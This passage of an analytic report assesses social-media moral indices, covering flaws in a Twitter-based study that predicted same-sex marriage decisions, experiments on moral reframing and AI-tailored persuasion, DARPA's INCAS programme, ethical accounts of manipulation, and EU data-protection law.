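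The researchers also chose the windows of one week and two months "through experimentation", apparently on the same decisions they were predicting. If they had tried ten pairs of windows, each with a true accuracy of 70%, chance would spread the scores on 46 decisions by about 7 points either way, and the best of the ten would be expected to score about 80%. This assumes that the ten sets of errors are unrelated. Overlapping windows make similar errors, so the best score would be inflated by less than this, but the paper doesn't report how many windows the researchers tried.

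They also used a decision tree to select the most useful features, but didn't state whether they repeated the selection inside each training group. If they selected features once, using all 46 decisions, the selection used the outcomes of the same decisions that the model was later tested on. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, list this among eight kinds of "leakage", in which a model is tested with information that it wouldn't have in real use. They collected reports of leakage and related errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. When they re-examined civil war prediction, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

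Two more of their categories apply to the marriage study. The study formed its five groups without regard to date, so a classifier could learn from decisions made in 2014 and then "predict" one from 2012. Subtracting the national average does not prevent this, because the outcomes of the later decisions are still in the training data. The study also formed the groups without regard to state. Twenty states accounted for 71% of the policy events, so many had more than one, and a classifier might have identified a state from an earlier or later decision.

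The choice of decisions probably made the task easier too. Zhang and Counts left out 12 that were still unsettled, such as rulings that a court had put on hold. Someone making real forecasts would not know in advance which rulings those would be. Zhang and Counts also left out measures against same-sex marriage, because it was unclear how to adapt the model to them.

Using tweets from the final week before a decision also causes problems. In Hawaii, the decision date was the day the governor signed the marriage bill, one day after the Senate passed it. Some of the tweets used to predict the outcome may therefore have been reactions to a vote that had nearly settled it. For many court rulings, nobody outside the court knows in advance which week will be the last.

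When the researchers used only tweets from several months before each decision, accuracy was still above 70%, although it varied a lot from week to week. This partly answers the last objection, since news of the final votes can't explain that accuracy. The tuning and the mixed-up dates still might explain it.

### The comparison with polls

The comparison with polls is weaker than the 10-point gap suggests. The researchers gathered 204 state polls, but some states had none, so polls could be used to predict 18% fewer decisions. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy on the roughly 38 decisions that polls covered. If the model made nine mistakes in all, its accuracy on those 38 could have been from 76% to 97%, depending on how many of the mistakes were among them. A 10-point gap on those decisions would be a difference of about four.

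The rule for polls was also very simple, predicting "pass" if most respondents in the latest poll supported same-sex marriage. The researchers acknowledge that political scientists have better methods, but they tried several ways of using the polls and reported the most accurate, so the polls also benefited from some tuning. Tweets have an advantage in coverage because they were available for states that no pollster had surveyed.

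### Predicting a decision and measuring an attitude

Even a perfect forecast of these decisions would not show that the model measured public attitudes. A Colorado House committee rejected a civil unions bill by 6 votes to 5, and Montana's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against a challenge to the state's ban. In each case, one different vote would have changed the outcome without any change in public attitudes.

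A poll can also measure opinion accurately and still predict the decision wrongly. For example, it might correctly find that most people in a state support same-sex marriage a week before a committee rejects it. An accuracy of 70% therefore depends both on how good the polls were and on how often decisions followed majority opinion.

Engagement, the most accurate single group of measures, didn't record anyone's opinion. States where more people tweeted about same-sex marriage were more likely to legalize it, perhaps because campaigns there were better organized. That could help someone forecast a vote, but a council would learn little from it about what residents think. The researchers write that they can't claim public opinion caused the decisions. Decisions can also influence public opinion. *Policy Change and Public Opinion* (2020) studies how the US Supreme Court's legalization of same-sex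 marriage in 2015 affected what people tweeted about gay rights.

### Later attempts

That ruling ended the state-by-state contest, so nobody can repeat the 46-decision test on new American decisions about same-sex marriage. Nobody seems to have published a repeat on another issue either.

The closest study is the researchers' own work on abortion policy. They used a model to predict which of 45 types each of 82 policies enacted by states in 2013 would be. The predictions were based on what had already passed in states with similar language on Twitter. This time the researchers selected features using only earlier events, and they compared the model with a simple one that chose the types of policy that had passed most often elsewhere. The Twitter model was 3.6 percentage points more accurate on average, or about three policies out of 82. The gain was larger for less common types of policy.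 Because the study only included policies that passed, it can't show whether tweets predict if a bill will pass.

Australia provided a better test of attitudes in 2017, when the government asked every voter by post whether to legalize same-sex marriage. Before the result, researchers at Griffith University published a forecast based on the sentiment of 458,565 tweets. Of these tweets, 72% supported Yes (*Social media study points to a close result*, The Conversation, 2017). Counting each user once lowered this to 57%, and adjusting for the shortage of older users lowered it to 49%, so the researchers expected Yes to lose narrowly.

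Yes won with 61.6%, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Marriage Law Postal Survey* (2017). Counting people instead of tweets roughly halved the error, from 10 points to 5, but adjusting for age then increased it to 12. Older people who tweeted may have differed from other older voters, or the software may have guessed ages badly. Early polls, some of which put support at 60% or more, were closer. But before Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage, every standard poll overstated the Yes vote by at least 7 points, according to Colwell's *RED C predicts #marrref vote with wisdom of crowds* (2015).

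### What a repeat would need

A repeat of the study would need many more decisions. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% for a tweet model and 70% for polls, and the two disagree on three decisions in ten. Researchers would need about 230 decisions for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. No single issue is likely to have that many, so they would have to combine several, such as abortion, guns and marijuana, and check that the model works on each.

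Researchers should follow the same steps as in a test against surveys, and also publish each forecast before the outcome is known. The rival predictors, all tested on the same decisions, should include the state's ideology, the party in control, the latest poll and a running count of the states that have already adopted the policy. In *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018), that count predicted reasonably well when a policy would become national law, but the traits of the first states to adopt it did not.

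A current language model could identify who or what the writer of a tweet wants to protect, which would solve much of the problem with harm words. It could also label stance, so researchers could test whether moral language adds anything beyond stance. At X's current price, 1.84 million posts would cost about $9,200, and the original researchers had to collect many more to end up with that number.

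If the aim is to measure attitudes, the model should predict the percentage of people who vote for a ballot measure, not just whether it passes.

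## Using moral scores to design public messages

Some people who build moral indices hope to use them both to predict what the public will decide and to change people's minds. Amjadi and John, for example, advised policymakers to match their messages about the war in Ukraine to each region's moral language.

Using moral scores to design public messages assumes, for example, that people who use a lot of loyalty language value loyalty, that an appeal to loyalty will persuade them better than a good general message, and that people who are persuaded will act on it. The link between words and values is weak, as Kennedy and colleagues found among Facebook users, so the other two assumptions need strong evidence of their own.

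Researchers judge messages by engagement, attitude change and behaviour. If a council sends residents a letter about a planned shelter, engagement is whether they reply to it or pass it on. Attitude change is whether recipients come to support the shelter more than similar people who didn't get the letter. Behaviour is what recipients then do, such as volunteering or voting for the plan. A letter that drew 500 replies from furious opponents would have high engagement, even if it changed nobody's mind.

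### Replies and reposts

Some kinds of moral language are associated with more engagement. In *Public Health Messaging on Twitter During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Rao, Sabri and colleagues (2025) studied posts by 489 public health experts from the first year of the pandemic, along with 786,000 replies. After adjusting for each expert's follower count, they found that posts with language about harm, cheating, betrayal or subversion tended to get more replies than posts with language about the corresponding virtues of care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Replies also tended to use the same moral foundation or emotion as the original post.

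These results provide little evidence about persuasion, because a reply may be an objection and the researchers didn't measure what anyone thought before or after reading. People may also have echoed a post because they were discussing the same event. The median number of replies was five, but one post drew 11,700, so a few heated arguments could account for much of the pattern.

An agency that chose its wording by the number of replies would probably come to write more accusatory posts. In the same data, angry posts tended to get angry replies, while joyful posts got fewer replies but friendlier ones.

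Fu and Rizoiu tried to predict which Twitter users had reposted a particular author more than five times, using moral profiles of the users. They built the profiles with their CHARM classifier, based on the most strongly moral tweets about COVID-19 from March and April 2020. The author's profile alone predicted reposting fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the reposter's profile alone.

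The moral profiles added little to what the researchers could predict from other information, such as how users had interacted. Removing the moral features lowered the full model's AUC from 0.92 to 0.90. An author's moral profile may also partly reflect how popular the author is. Someone who reposts the same author six times probably agreed with that author to begin with, so a repost is better evidence of existing agreement than of persuasion.

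Fu and Rizoiu also cite *Targeting audiences' moral values shapes misinformation sharing*, by Abdurahman and colleagues (2025), as linking sharing to the match between a post's moral framing and its audience's values. This is closer to what a message designer wants to know, but the study still measured sharing, and its subject was misinformation. If matching helps false claims spread, an agency can't treat a matched message's popularity as a sign that the message is sound.

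### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the moral values its audience already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer carried out the best-known experiments. In 2013 they reported that American conservatives supported environmental protection more after reading a purity argument about filth and contamination than after reading about harm to nature. In 2015 they reported that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more when the argument stressed that gay couples were patriotic Americans, and that liberals supported military spending more when the argument stressed fairness.

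These experiments are much better evidence of persuasion than replies or reposts, because the researchers assigned the messages at random and then asked people for their views. But they asked soon after people read the message, so the results don't show how long the change lasts.

Later results are more mixed. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports two studies that tested messages about the two main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. Tailoring, which means giving different groups or people different messages according to traits inferred about them, is only worthwhile if the better argument differs between audiences. If a loyalty argument works better than a fairness argument for everyone, a campaign should simply use the loyalty argument. In the second study, the statistical test for whether the better argument differed between audiences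 was not significant for two of the three outcomes and was borderline for the third. The researchers still concluded from both studies that moral reframing can be effective.

*Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours* examined messages about refugees. Appeals to care, and sometimes to fairness, made some groups more willing to vote for a pro-refugee candidate. The appeals did not change people's concern about the number of refugees, their views on refugee policy, or their behaviour.

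It is also unclear why reframing works when it does. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* suggests that people find an argument more convincing when it fits what they already believe. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* cites research supporting this idea, but also research suggesting that a reframed message works partly because readers think it comes from their own side. If the second explanation is right, a council may achieve little by changing its vocabulary when residents see it as belonging to the other side, because they know who sent the letter.

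### From hurricane tweets to donations

Hoover, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral framing and charitable donation*, took nearly every step an index builder would need, from reading posts to measuring behaviour. They first looked for links between moral values and sentiment about donating in tweets posted during Hurricane Sandy in the United States in 2012. They then tested the patterns they found in a series of preregistered experiments. The table shows the results for appeals to care and loyalty.

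| Study | What the researchers measured | Link with care and loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Donation sentiment in tweets | Positive |
| 2 and 3 | How strongly people thought an appeal would motivate donations | Positive |
| 4 | Hypothetical donations | No reliable effect |
| 5 | Real donations | No reliable effect |

If the researchers had stopped after the third study, they would have had good reason to recommend appeals to care and loyalty, because both the tweets and people's own judgment of what would motivate giving supported such appeals. A charity that checked its wording with a focus group would probably have made the same mistake.

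Perhaps people who already wanted to help wrote about care and loyalty, and their words reflected their generosity rather than causing it. Hoover and colleagues conclude that social-media analysis can suggest hypotheses, but that researchers should pair it with controlled experiments.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in more recent experiments with chatbots. Researchers varied the emotional language or personality of a chatbot that discussed charitable giving. The changes affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations.

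### Vaccination brochures in the Netherlands

*Using moral foundations in government communication to reduce vaccine hesitancy* (Heine and Wolters, 2021) compares the moral language in Dutch government brochures with vaccination rates from the national register. Parents receive these brochures before their child is due for a vaccination. The researchers counted the moral words in 22 brochures from 2011 to 2019, using a Dutch translation of the Moral Foundations Dictionary and a separate list for liberty, which some psychologists treat as a sixth foundation.

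The table gives the estimated change in the vaccination rate, in percentage points, when a moral foundation's share of the words in a brochure rises by one percentage point. Each range covers six versions of the analysis.

| Moral foundation | Estimated change in vaccination rate |
|---|---|
| Authority | +22.5 to +44.4 |
| Liberty | +3.6 to +4.3 |
| Purity | −0.1 to +0.8 |
| Care | −2.0 to +0.7 |
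| Loyalty | −14.5 to −5.8 |
| Fairness | No estimate, because the brochures never used it |

Heine and Wolters conclude that authority and liberty language seems to reduce vaccine hesitancy, while loyalty language seems to increase it. The brochures mostly used care and purity words, which had little or no clear relationship with uptake. The researchers suggest that the government could start by using fewer care and purity words.

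The authority figure is too large to take literally. Authority words made up about 0.13% of the text in 2019, or two or three words in a 2,000-word brochure, so a rise of one percentage point in that share would be far outside the range found in the brochures. In a second version of the analysis, each additional authority word went with a rise of about 1 percentage point in the vaccination rate. A typical year group has about 184,000 children, so taken literally, this would mean that the parents of about 1,800 children were persuaded by one extra word.

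It's more likely that something else changed at about the same time as the wording. Heine and Wolters acknowledge that they did not account for disease outbreaks or bad publicity about vaccines, and that they don't know whether parents read the brochures. Their largest analysis has nearly 29,000 observations because it covers every Dutch municipality, but parents everywhere received the same brochures, so there were only 22 texts to compare.

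The study also shows how hard it is to choose a message based on an audience's values. An earlier survey found that the most hesitant parents put more emphasis on purity and liberty, so a designer who followed it would have added both kinds of language. Liberty words were associated with higher uptake, but purity words made little difference. The largest estimate was for authority, which the survey did not single out.

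Heine and Wolters suggest that future researchers randomly assign families to brochure versions, and the Netherlands has enough families for such a trial. If the government assigned families individually, it would need about 8,100 per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 94% to 95%. A trial of two versions would require less than a tenth of one year group.

### What tailoring adds to a good general message

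Language models can write a different message for every reader at almost no cost, but they can also write general messages that persuade. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved people's views of policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference. The case for tailoring therefore depends on how much more persuasive a tailored message is than a general one.

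The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a position, while a control group had no such conversation.

The models moved participants' opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale without any personal information about them. Personal information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The researchers tried three ways of using it, from including it in the prompt to training models on it, and none added more than 1 point.

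Other changes had larger effects. The researchers told the models to use one of eight persuasion strategies or gave them a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. An instruction to use moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic one. This is evidence against assuming that moral language is the best way to persuade, though it doesn't directly contradict Feinberg and Willer, because a carefully written argument for a known audience may work better than a model's improvised one.

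When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to provide information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A public agency that used a model in this way would have to check everything the model wrote.

Conversation's advantage over a written message had nearly disappeared after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.8 points immediately after the experiment, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message. A month later, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0 points. An agency that can only send a letter may therefore lose little in the long run.

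#### Other experiments

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Compared with people whose model backed the rival, participants became more likely to say they would vote for the model's candidate, by 2 to 3 points in the United States, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland.

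In Poland, some participants talked to a model that did not personalize its arguments, which made no significant difference to their choice of candidate. Personalization seemed to make supporters of one candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, more likely to say they would vote, but supporters of his rival did not show this pattern. Facts mattered more in at least one case. When the researchers told the model to argue for the Canadian candidate Pierre Poilievre without using facts, its effect fell from 9.8 points to about 3.

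An experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which participants debated either a person or GPT-4, is often cited as evidence that tailoring works. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reports that GPT-4 with access to personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%. That figure compares GPT-4 with human opponents, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effects of everything else that makes GPT-4 persuasive.

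The original paper reported that GPT-4 had a significant advantage when given personal information, compared with GPT-4 without it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment was too small to tell whether personalization helped a great deal or not at all.

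Some results are more favourable to tailoring. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's personality or political ideology. People rated the matched messages more persuasive, and matching also affected outcomes such as their willingness to pay or donate. Ratings alone would be weak evidence because people can think well of a message without changing their attitude, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out.

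In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two donation experiments. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, perhaps because readers felt the message was meant for someone else.

Tailoring might also work slowly, by building trust over many conversations, which a single-session study would miss. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a model every day for five days. Repeated use did more than personalization to change how competent, useful and close people found the model. The topic was personal advice rather than politics, so the result is only weak evidence about persuasion.

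#### Why the gain is small

Tailoring can help only to the extent that people respond differently to the same message. Suppose the council has one letter about fairness and another about care. Half the residents would move 6 points towards supporting the shelter after the fairness letter and 4 after the care letter, and the other half would do the reverse. Sending everyone the same letter gains an average of 5 points, and sending each resident the letter that moves them more gains 6. If both letters moved everybody by 5 points, tailoring would add nothing.

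Hackenburg and colleagues argue their results fit the view that people differ only a little in this way. A small gain can still matter in a close national vote, but a council would struggle to detect it. With nearly 77,000 participants, the margin of error on the 0.43-point estimate was about 0.2 points. By rough scaling, a trial with 1,000 residents would have a margin of nearly 2 points.

There are three reasons to apply these figures cautiously. Nature Asia notes that participants in the *Nature* experiments knew the model would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to have long political conversations with an AI outside a survey. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones might be better at persuasion in general and at tailoring.

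### Tailoring by values inferred from posts

In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had told the researchers what they thought and why. A moral index gives much weaker information about people's views and reasons, and a wrong guess about them can make a message worse.

Suppose a matched message does *g* points better than a good general message and a mismatched one does *l* points worse. If the agency guesses people's values correctly with probability *p*, the average gain from tailoring is

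*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*.

Guesses based on the moral words in Kennedy and colleagues' Facebook data would be right about 60% of the time for purity and 53% for fairness. The table assumes that a match gains 1 point.

| Share of guesses that are right | Average gain if a mismatch costs 1 point | Average gain if a mismatch costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (fairness) | +0.06 | −0.41 |
| 60% (purity) | +0.20 | −0.20 |
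| 80% | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| 100% | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The gains and losses are invented, but the table shows how quickly errors reduce the benefit of tailoring. With 60% accuracy, tailoring keeps only a fifth of its potential gain if the loss from a mismatch equals the gain from a match. If the loss is twice the gain, the agency would do better to send everyone the general message.

Tailoring messages to whole regions, as Amjadi and John propose, avoids guessing about individuals, but a message chosen to suit a region's average would still be a poor match for many residents. If average concern for purity were half a standard deviation higher in one town than in another, which would be a large difference, about 31% of people in the first town would still care less about purity than the average person in the second.

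The most common moral language in a region may also not be that of the people a message is meant to reach. Message designers usually want to reach people who are not yet convinced, while an index mostly reflects those who post most. *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a different approach, used to design messages for American conservatives. The researchers first surveyed people about their values and their views on masks. People who scored high on care and fairness were already more likely to wear masks, so the researchers ruled out those values as themes. They chose loyalty because it was associated with opposition to masks, and personal liberty because of the reasons people gave for not wearing one.

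An index is more useful for finding out which objections to answer. If posts show that residents of one district think they get every shelter, the council can publish where its shelters are and explain how it chose the site. If the complaint is correct, it can change the plan. The council doesn't need to know anyone's moral profile for this, and the experiments suggest that relevant facts persuade people at least as well as moral vocabulary does. The council should still test the letter on a random sample of residents, compare it with a plain version and with no letter, and measure support rather than replies.

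### INCAS: sorting audiences by their values

The US military has paid for research on a similar idea. In 2021 its research agency, DARPA, began the Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS) programme. Its stated purpose was defensive: to help American analysts detect and track other countries' influence campaigns online. DARPA's *INCAS* page says that analysts were doing much of this work by hand, searching for keywords and reading hundreds or thousands of documents. They could easily miss a new or slow campaign that had not yet produced many messages.

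When DARPA (2021) announced the programme's research teams, it said they would divide the people responding to these campaigns into segments, partly by "worldviews, morals, and values". DARPA hypothesised that these traits would predict how people respond to geopolitical influence better than the personality and demographic traits that marketers use.

The announcement divided the work as follows.

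| Task | Teams |
|---|---|
| Detecting signs of influence in posts in several languages | Smart Information Flow Technologies; Protagonist Technology; University of Southern California |
| Dividing audiences into segments | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign; University of Southern California |
| Modelling campaigns over time and across platforms | Uncharted Software |
| Supplying a testbed and data | Lockheed Martin |
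| Evaluating the tools | University of Maryland |

The Washington Times (2021) reported that DARPA planned to spend $59.5 million over four years. The University of Illinois said it would receive $5.8 million of that. John Hultquist of the cybersecurity company Mandiant told the newspaper that building such a capability was "absolutely the right thing to do". His colleagues had just uncovered a pro-China campaign aimed at Asian Americans.

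Knowing which groups a hostile campaign is likely to anger lets analysts warn those groups or correct false claims early, which is a good reason to study audiences. But the same knowledge would help anyone who wanted to anger those groups. For example, one of DARPA's slides plotted an audience's risk of an emotional response to issues such as gun control, climate change and immigration, and a tool that produced such a chart reliably would be equally useful for running a campaign.

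According to the Washington Times, the programme's manager, Brian Kettler, said that agencies could use the tools beyond detection, to help spread American narratives around the world and to stop online content from going viral. Kettler also said that DARPA's job was to build the tools and that it did not decide how the government would use them. The programme itself was not developing a system for countermeasures.

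In October 2021, nobody had yet chosen which agencies would use the tools. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, but its page names no users and gives no results on whether moral values predicted people's responses. Later uses may be hard to trace because Kettler hoped to make the audience-analysis algorithms available to companies and academic researchers as well as the government.

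## When tailored policy messages become manipulation

A public agency that knows what an audience values can use that knowledge to explain a policy clearly or to steer people without their noticing. Checking a message's facts isn't enough to distinguish explanation from manipulation, because people can also be manipulated with true statements. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. An honest argument can also do that, so philosophers have tried to work out what else makes influence manipulative.

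### Accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think the damage to people's autonomy goes deeper than any financial loss. Secrecy matters because people who know someone is trying to influence them can ask why and allow for it. Suppose the council in the shelter town secretly arranged for a resident's friends to send her articles about homeless children before a vote. Every article might be accurate, but if she found out, she could reasonably feel that the council had interfered with her decision.

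One objection to the view that manipulation is hidden influence is that some manipulation is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes constant nagging and threats to sulk or withdraw friendship among typical manipulative tactics, and the target would almost certainly notice both. Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that people can resist pressure they can see, and that pressure nobody could resist is coercion rather than manipulation.

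Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to weigh reasons, as images that flash by too quickly to notice would. Critics of this view imagine a candidate who scatters biblical references through his speeches so that religious voters will think he is like them. The voters are reasoning when they take the references as evidence that he shares their priorities, and his strategy depends on it. Yet if he is only pretending, he still seems to be manipulating them. A council that borrows a group's moral vocabulary could manipulate people in the same way, because some research suggests that reframed messages work partly by seeming to come from the audience's own side.

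Accounts based on weakness focus on what the manipulator exploits, such as fear, guilt or exhaustion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says the most influential account is a related one, which treats manipulation as trickery. On this view, manipulators try to make people believe, want or feel something that the manipulators think is inappropriate. A health official would be manipulating parents by trying to make them more afraid of measles than the official thought the risk justified. The paper argues that the trickery account fails, although it explains many standard cases.

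Another proposal is that manipulation is careless influence, where the influencer wants a message to work but doesn't care whether it gives people good reasons. This description fits the use of moral indices well. An official who chooses a loyalty appeal because loyalty is at the top of a chart may hide nothing and frighten nobody, but may never have asked whether loyalty is a good reason to support the policy.

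### Four uses of a moral index

Suppose a health agency wants more parents to vaccinate their children against measles. The table applies the three main accounts to four things the agency might do with a moral index.

| What the agency does | Hidden influence? | Bypasses reason? | Exploits weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns which worries to answer | No, if it explains how it learned them | No | No |
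| Publishes one message in several moral vocabularies | No | Not usually | Only if a version plays on fear or guilt |
| Shows each group only the version matched to its inferred values | Yes, unless it tells them | Not usually | Possibly |
| Floods a platform with these messages from disguised accounts | Yes | Partly | Yes |

In the first case, the agency might find that parents in one district are asking whether the vaccine contains pork gelatine, while parents in another complain that the clinic closes before they finish work. It can publish the ingredients and extend the opening hours. This is ordinary public service and is not objectionable under any of the accounts. Collecting the posts can still raise a privacy problem, because parents who complained to their friends may not have expected a health agency to do so.

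In the second case, the agency puts three arguments on the same page: vaccination protects babies too young for the vaccine, it is fair for everyone to share the effort, and getting vaccinated is a way for neighbours to look after each other. Readers can compare the arguments and ignore any that don't persuade them. Under the careless-influence account, officials must also believe that each argument is a good reason and not merely an effective one.

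In the third case, the agency can use exactly the same sentences, but a parent who sees the loyalty version doesn't know that the agency has guessed at his values or that other parents are reading something else. This is most clearly manipulation under the hidden-influence account. Defenders of the agency could point out that the parent still gets a genuine reason, so nobody has bypassed his judgement. However, the agency can also manipulate by leaving things out. If tests showed that mentioning rare side effects put off readers of the loyalty version, and the agency cut the mention from that version alone, every remaining sentence could be true, but the agency would still have decided for those parents which facts they should consider.

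A simple test for manipulation is whether the agency would send the message with a note explaining why it chose that version, such as "We chose this version because posts from your area often mention loyalty." If officials think the note would stop the message from working, they are relying on readers not knowing how it was chosen.

The fourth case is manipulative on any of these accounts. The agency misleads readers about who is speaking and how many people agree. People often have good reason to treat their neighbours' opinions as evidence, especially when they lack time to study a question, and the disguised posts exploit that habit. The reasons in the posts may be sound, so the table lists the agency as only partly bypassing readers' reason.

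### The argument over tailoring

People have always adapted what they say to their audience. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* advises speakers to consider the character of their listeners, and a good doctor explains the same operation differently to an engineer and a frightened child. Officials who write only in the moral vocabulary that comes naturally to them favor some readers over others. People like themselves will understand them most easily, and others may wrongly conclude that they have nothing to gain from the policy.

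Tailoring might also save lives. Suppose a vaccination campaign reaches the parents of 500,000 children, and tailored messages raise the vaccination rate by 0.1 percentage points more than a general message would. Then 500 more children would be vaccinated. Most experiments could not detect a gain that small, but it would matter to the children's families. Defenders can add that companies and political campaigns already tailor their messages, some of which are false, and that an agency that refuses to tailor its own gives them an advantage.

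Critics can accept all of this and still object to the secrecy. A doctor's patient can see who is talking and ask questions, but someone who receives a secretly matched message cannot properly do either. The defender's best reply is to propose publishing every version and saying who received it. That would remove much of the objection, but people would have to know the archive existed and look at it, so a notice on the message itself would help more.

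Only the extra benefit of tailoring over a good general message can justify inferring people's values, and in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that benefit was small. In the vaccination example, the agency would need evidence for the 0.1-point gain, and would have to show that it couldn't get the same 500 vaccinations by opening clinics on Saturdays.

#### Power and promises

A government also has more power than most people who try to persuade the public. It can combine posts with other records, use its opponents' taxes to promote a policy, and enforce that policy if it wins. A resident who disagrees cannot study the officials in the same way. Defenders may reply that elected governments have a duty to explain and promote their policies and that voters can remove them, but this defence also depends on the government publishing its messages, because voters can only hold officials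 responsible for messages they know about.

Tailoring makes it easier to make inconsistent promises. Suppose the council tells residents who value authority that the shelter will have strict rules and a curfew, and tells those who value care that it will turn nobody away. Each promise sounds reasonable, but the council can't keep both if a family arrives after the curfew. If everyone received the same letter, somebody would probably notice the conflict. A defender of tailoring could fairly reply that this is an objection to inconsistent promises, not different wording, and that one official could check every version against a single list of commitments. The official would have to check what people will reasonably understand each version to mean, as well as its literal wording.

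The European Union raises a broader version of the objection in *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which governs political advertising. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal rules, targeting by personal data can fragment public debate and lead to "the manipulation of the electorate". Residents who have each read a different case for the shelter may struggle to debate it together. Defenders of tailoring can answer that residents already have different concerns, and that sending everyone the same official letter won't change that. Publishing all the arguments would at least let each group see what the others had heard.

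#### Officials who follow an opinion they have shaped

An agency can also mistake the effect of its own campaign for public demand. Suppose residents write 200 moral posts about the shelter in a week, half of them supportive. The council then starts a campaign that changes nobody's mind, but its supporters like the slogan and repeat it in 60 extra posts. The supportive share rises from 50% to about 62% (160 of 260). If the council cites this increase as a reason to expand the campaign, it is relying on evidence that the campaign helped to produce.

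Officials do nothing wrong by persuading people openly, and representatives often have to lead opinion as well as follow it. If a survey shows that support really has risen, the council may say so, but it should also say that it campaigned for the increase, instead of presenting it as an independent request from the public. To find out whether the campaign persuaded residents or only led people to repeat its slogan, the council could survey residents before and after the campaign, and delay the campaign in some randomly chosen districts until after the second survey. The index alone can't show this, even if the council removes exact copies of the slogan, because supporters may paraphrase it.

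### Harm to people who do not post

A faulty index can harm people without any manipulation, by leading officials to overlook them. Suppose the council has to choose between two districts for the shelter. Each has 5,000 adults, 1,500 of whom object to a site in their own district. In the north, one objector in ten posts about it, so the council sees 150 objectors. In the south, only one in a hundred posts, so it sees 15. A council that picks the site with fewer visible objectors will choose the south, even though opposition is equally common in both districts.

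If the council uses the same method for the next unpopular building, the south may get that one too. Residents who work long hours, lack internet access or fear their neighbours' reactions would carry more of the burden each time. Neither honest messages nor consent from everyone who posts would fix this, because the people harmed supplied no data. They may never learn that an index affected the decision.

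Hearings and surveys also miss people. A parent who can't attend an evening meeting may be able to post at midnight, so in some towns an index could include people the older methods left out. The council therefore needs to know who is missing from each source. If a district has few posts, the council should treat this as a lack of information and telephone or visit residents there before choosing a site.

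### European Union law

#### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. Organizations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that meets certain conditions.

These rules also apply when an agency infers people's beliefs instead of asking about them. The recitals of the European Union's advertising regulation explain that profiling from ordinary data counts as using protected data if it sorts people by political, religious or philosophical belief, even if the results are wrong. An agency that labels people "high purity" as a substitute for "religious" would therefore still be handling protected data. It is less clear whether a score for care or loyalty reveals a philosophical belief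 when nobody uses it to infer anything else.

Posting in public doesn't mean consenting to every use of the post. The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have plainly made public themselves, which might cover someone who writes "I am a socialist". The exception is much harder to apply to someone who calls a churchyard sacred and has never mentioned the political views that a model infers from that remark.

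Truly anonymous totals fall outside the GDPR, but the agency usually has to collect and score personal posts to produce them, and the law covers that work. The GDPR also does little for people who don't post, since its rights mostly belong to those whose data an organization processes. A bad decision based on anonymous totals could harm them, and they would have no data to inspect or correct.

The EU is considering changes to these rules. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed their negotiating position. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so agencies should not treat this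 position as law.

#### The AI Act

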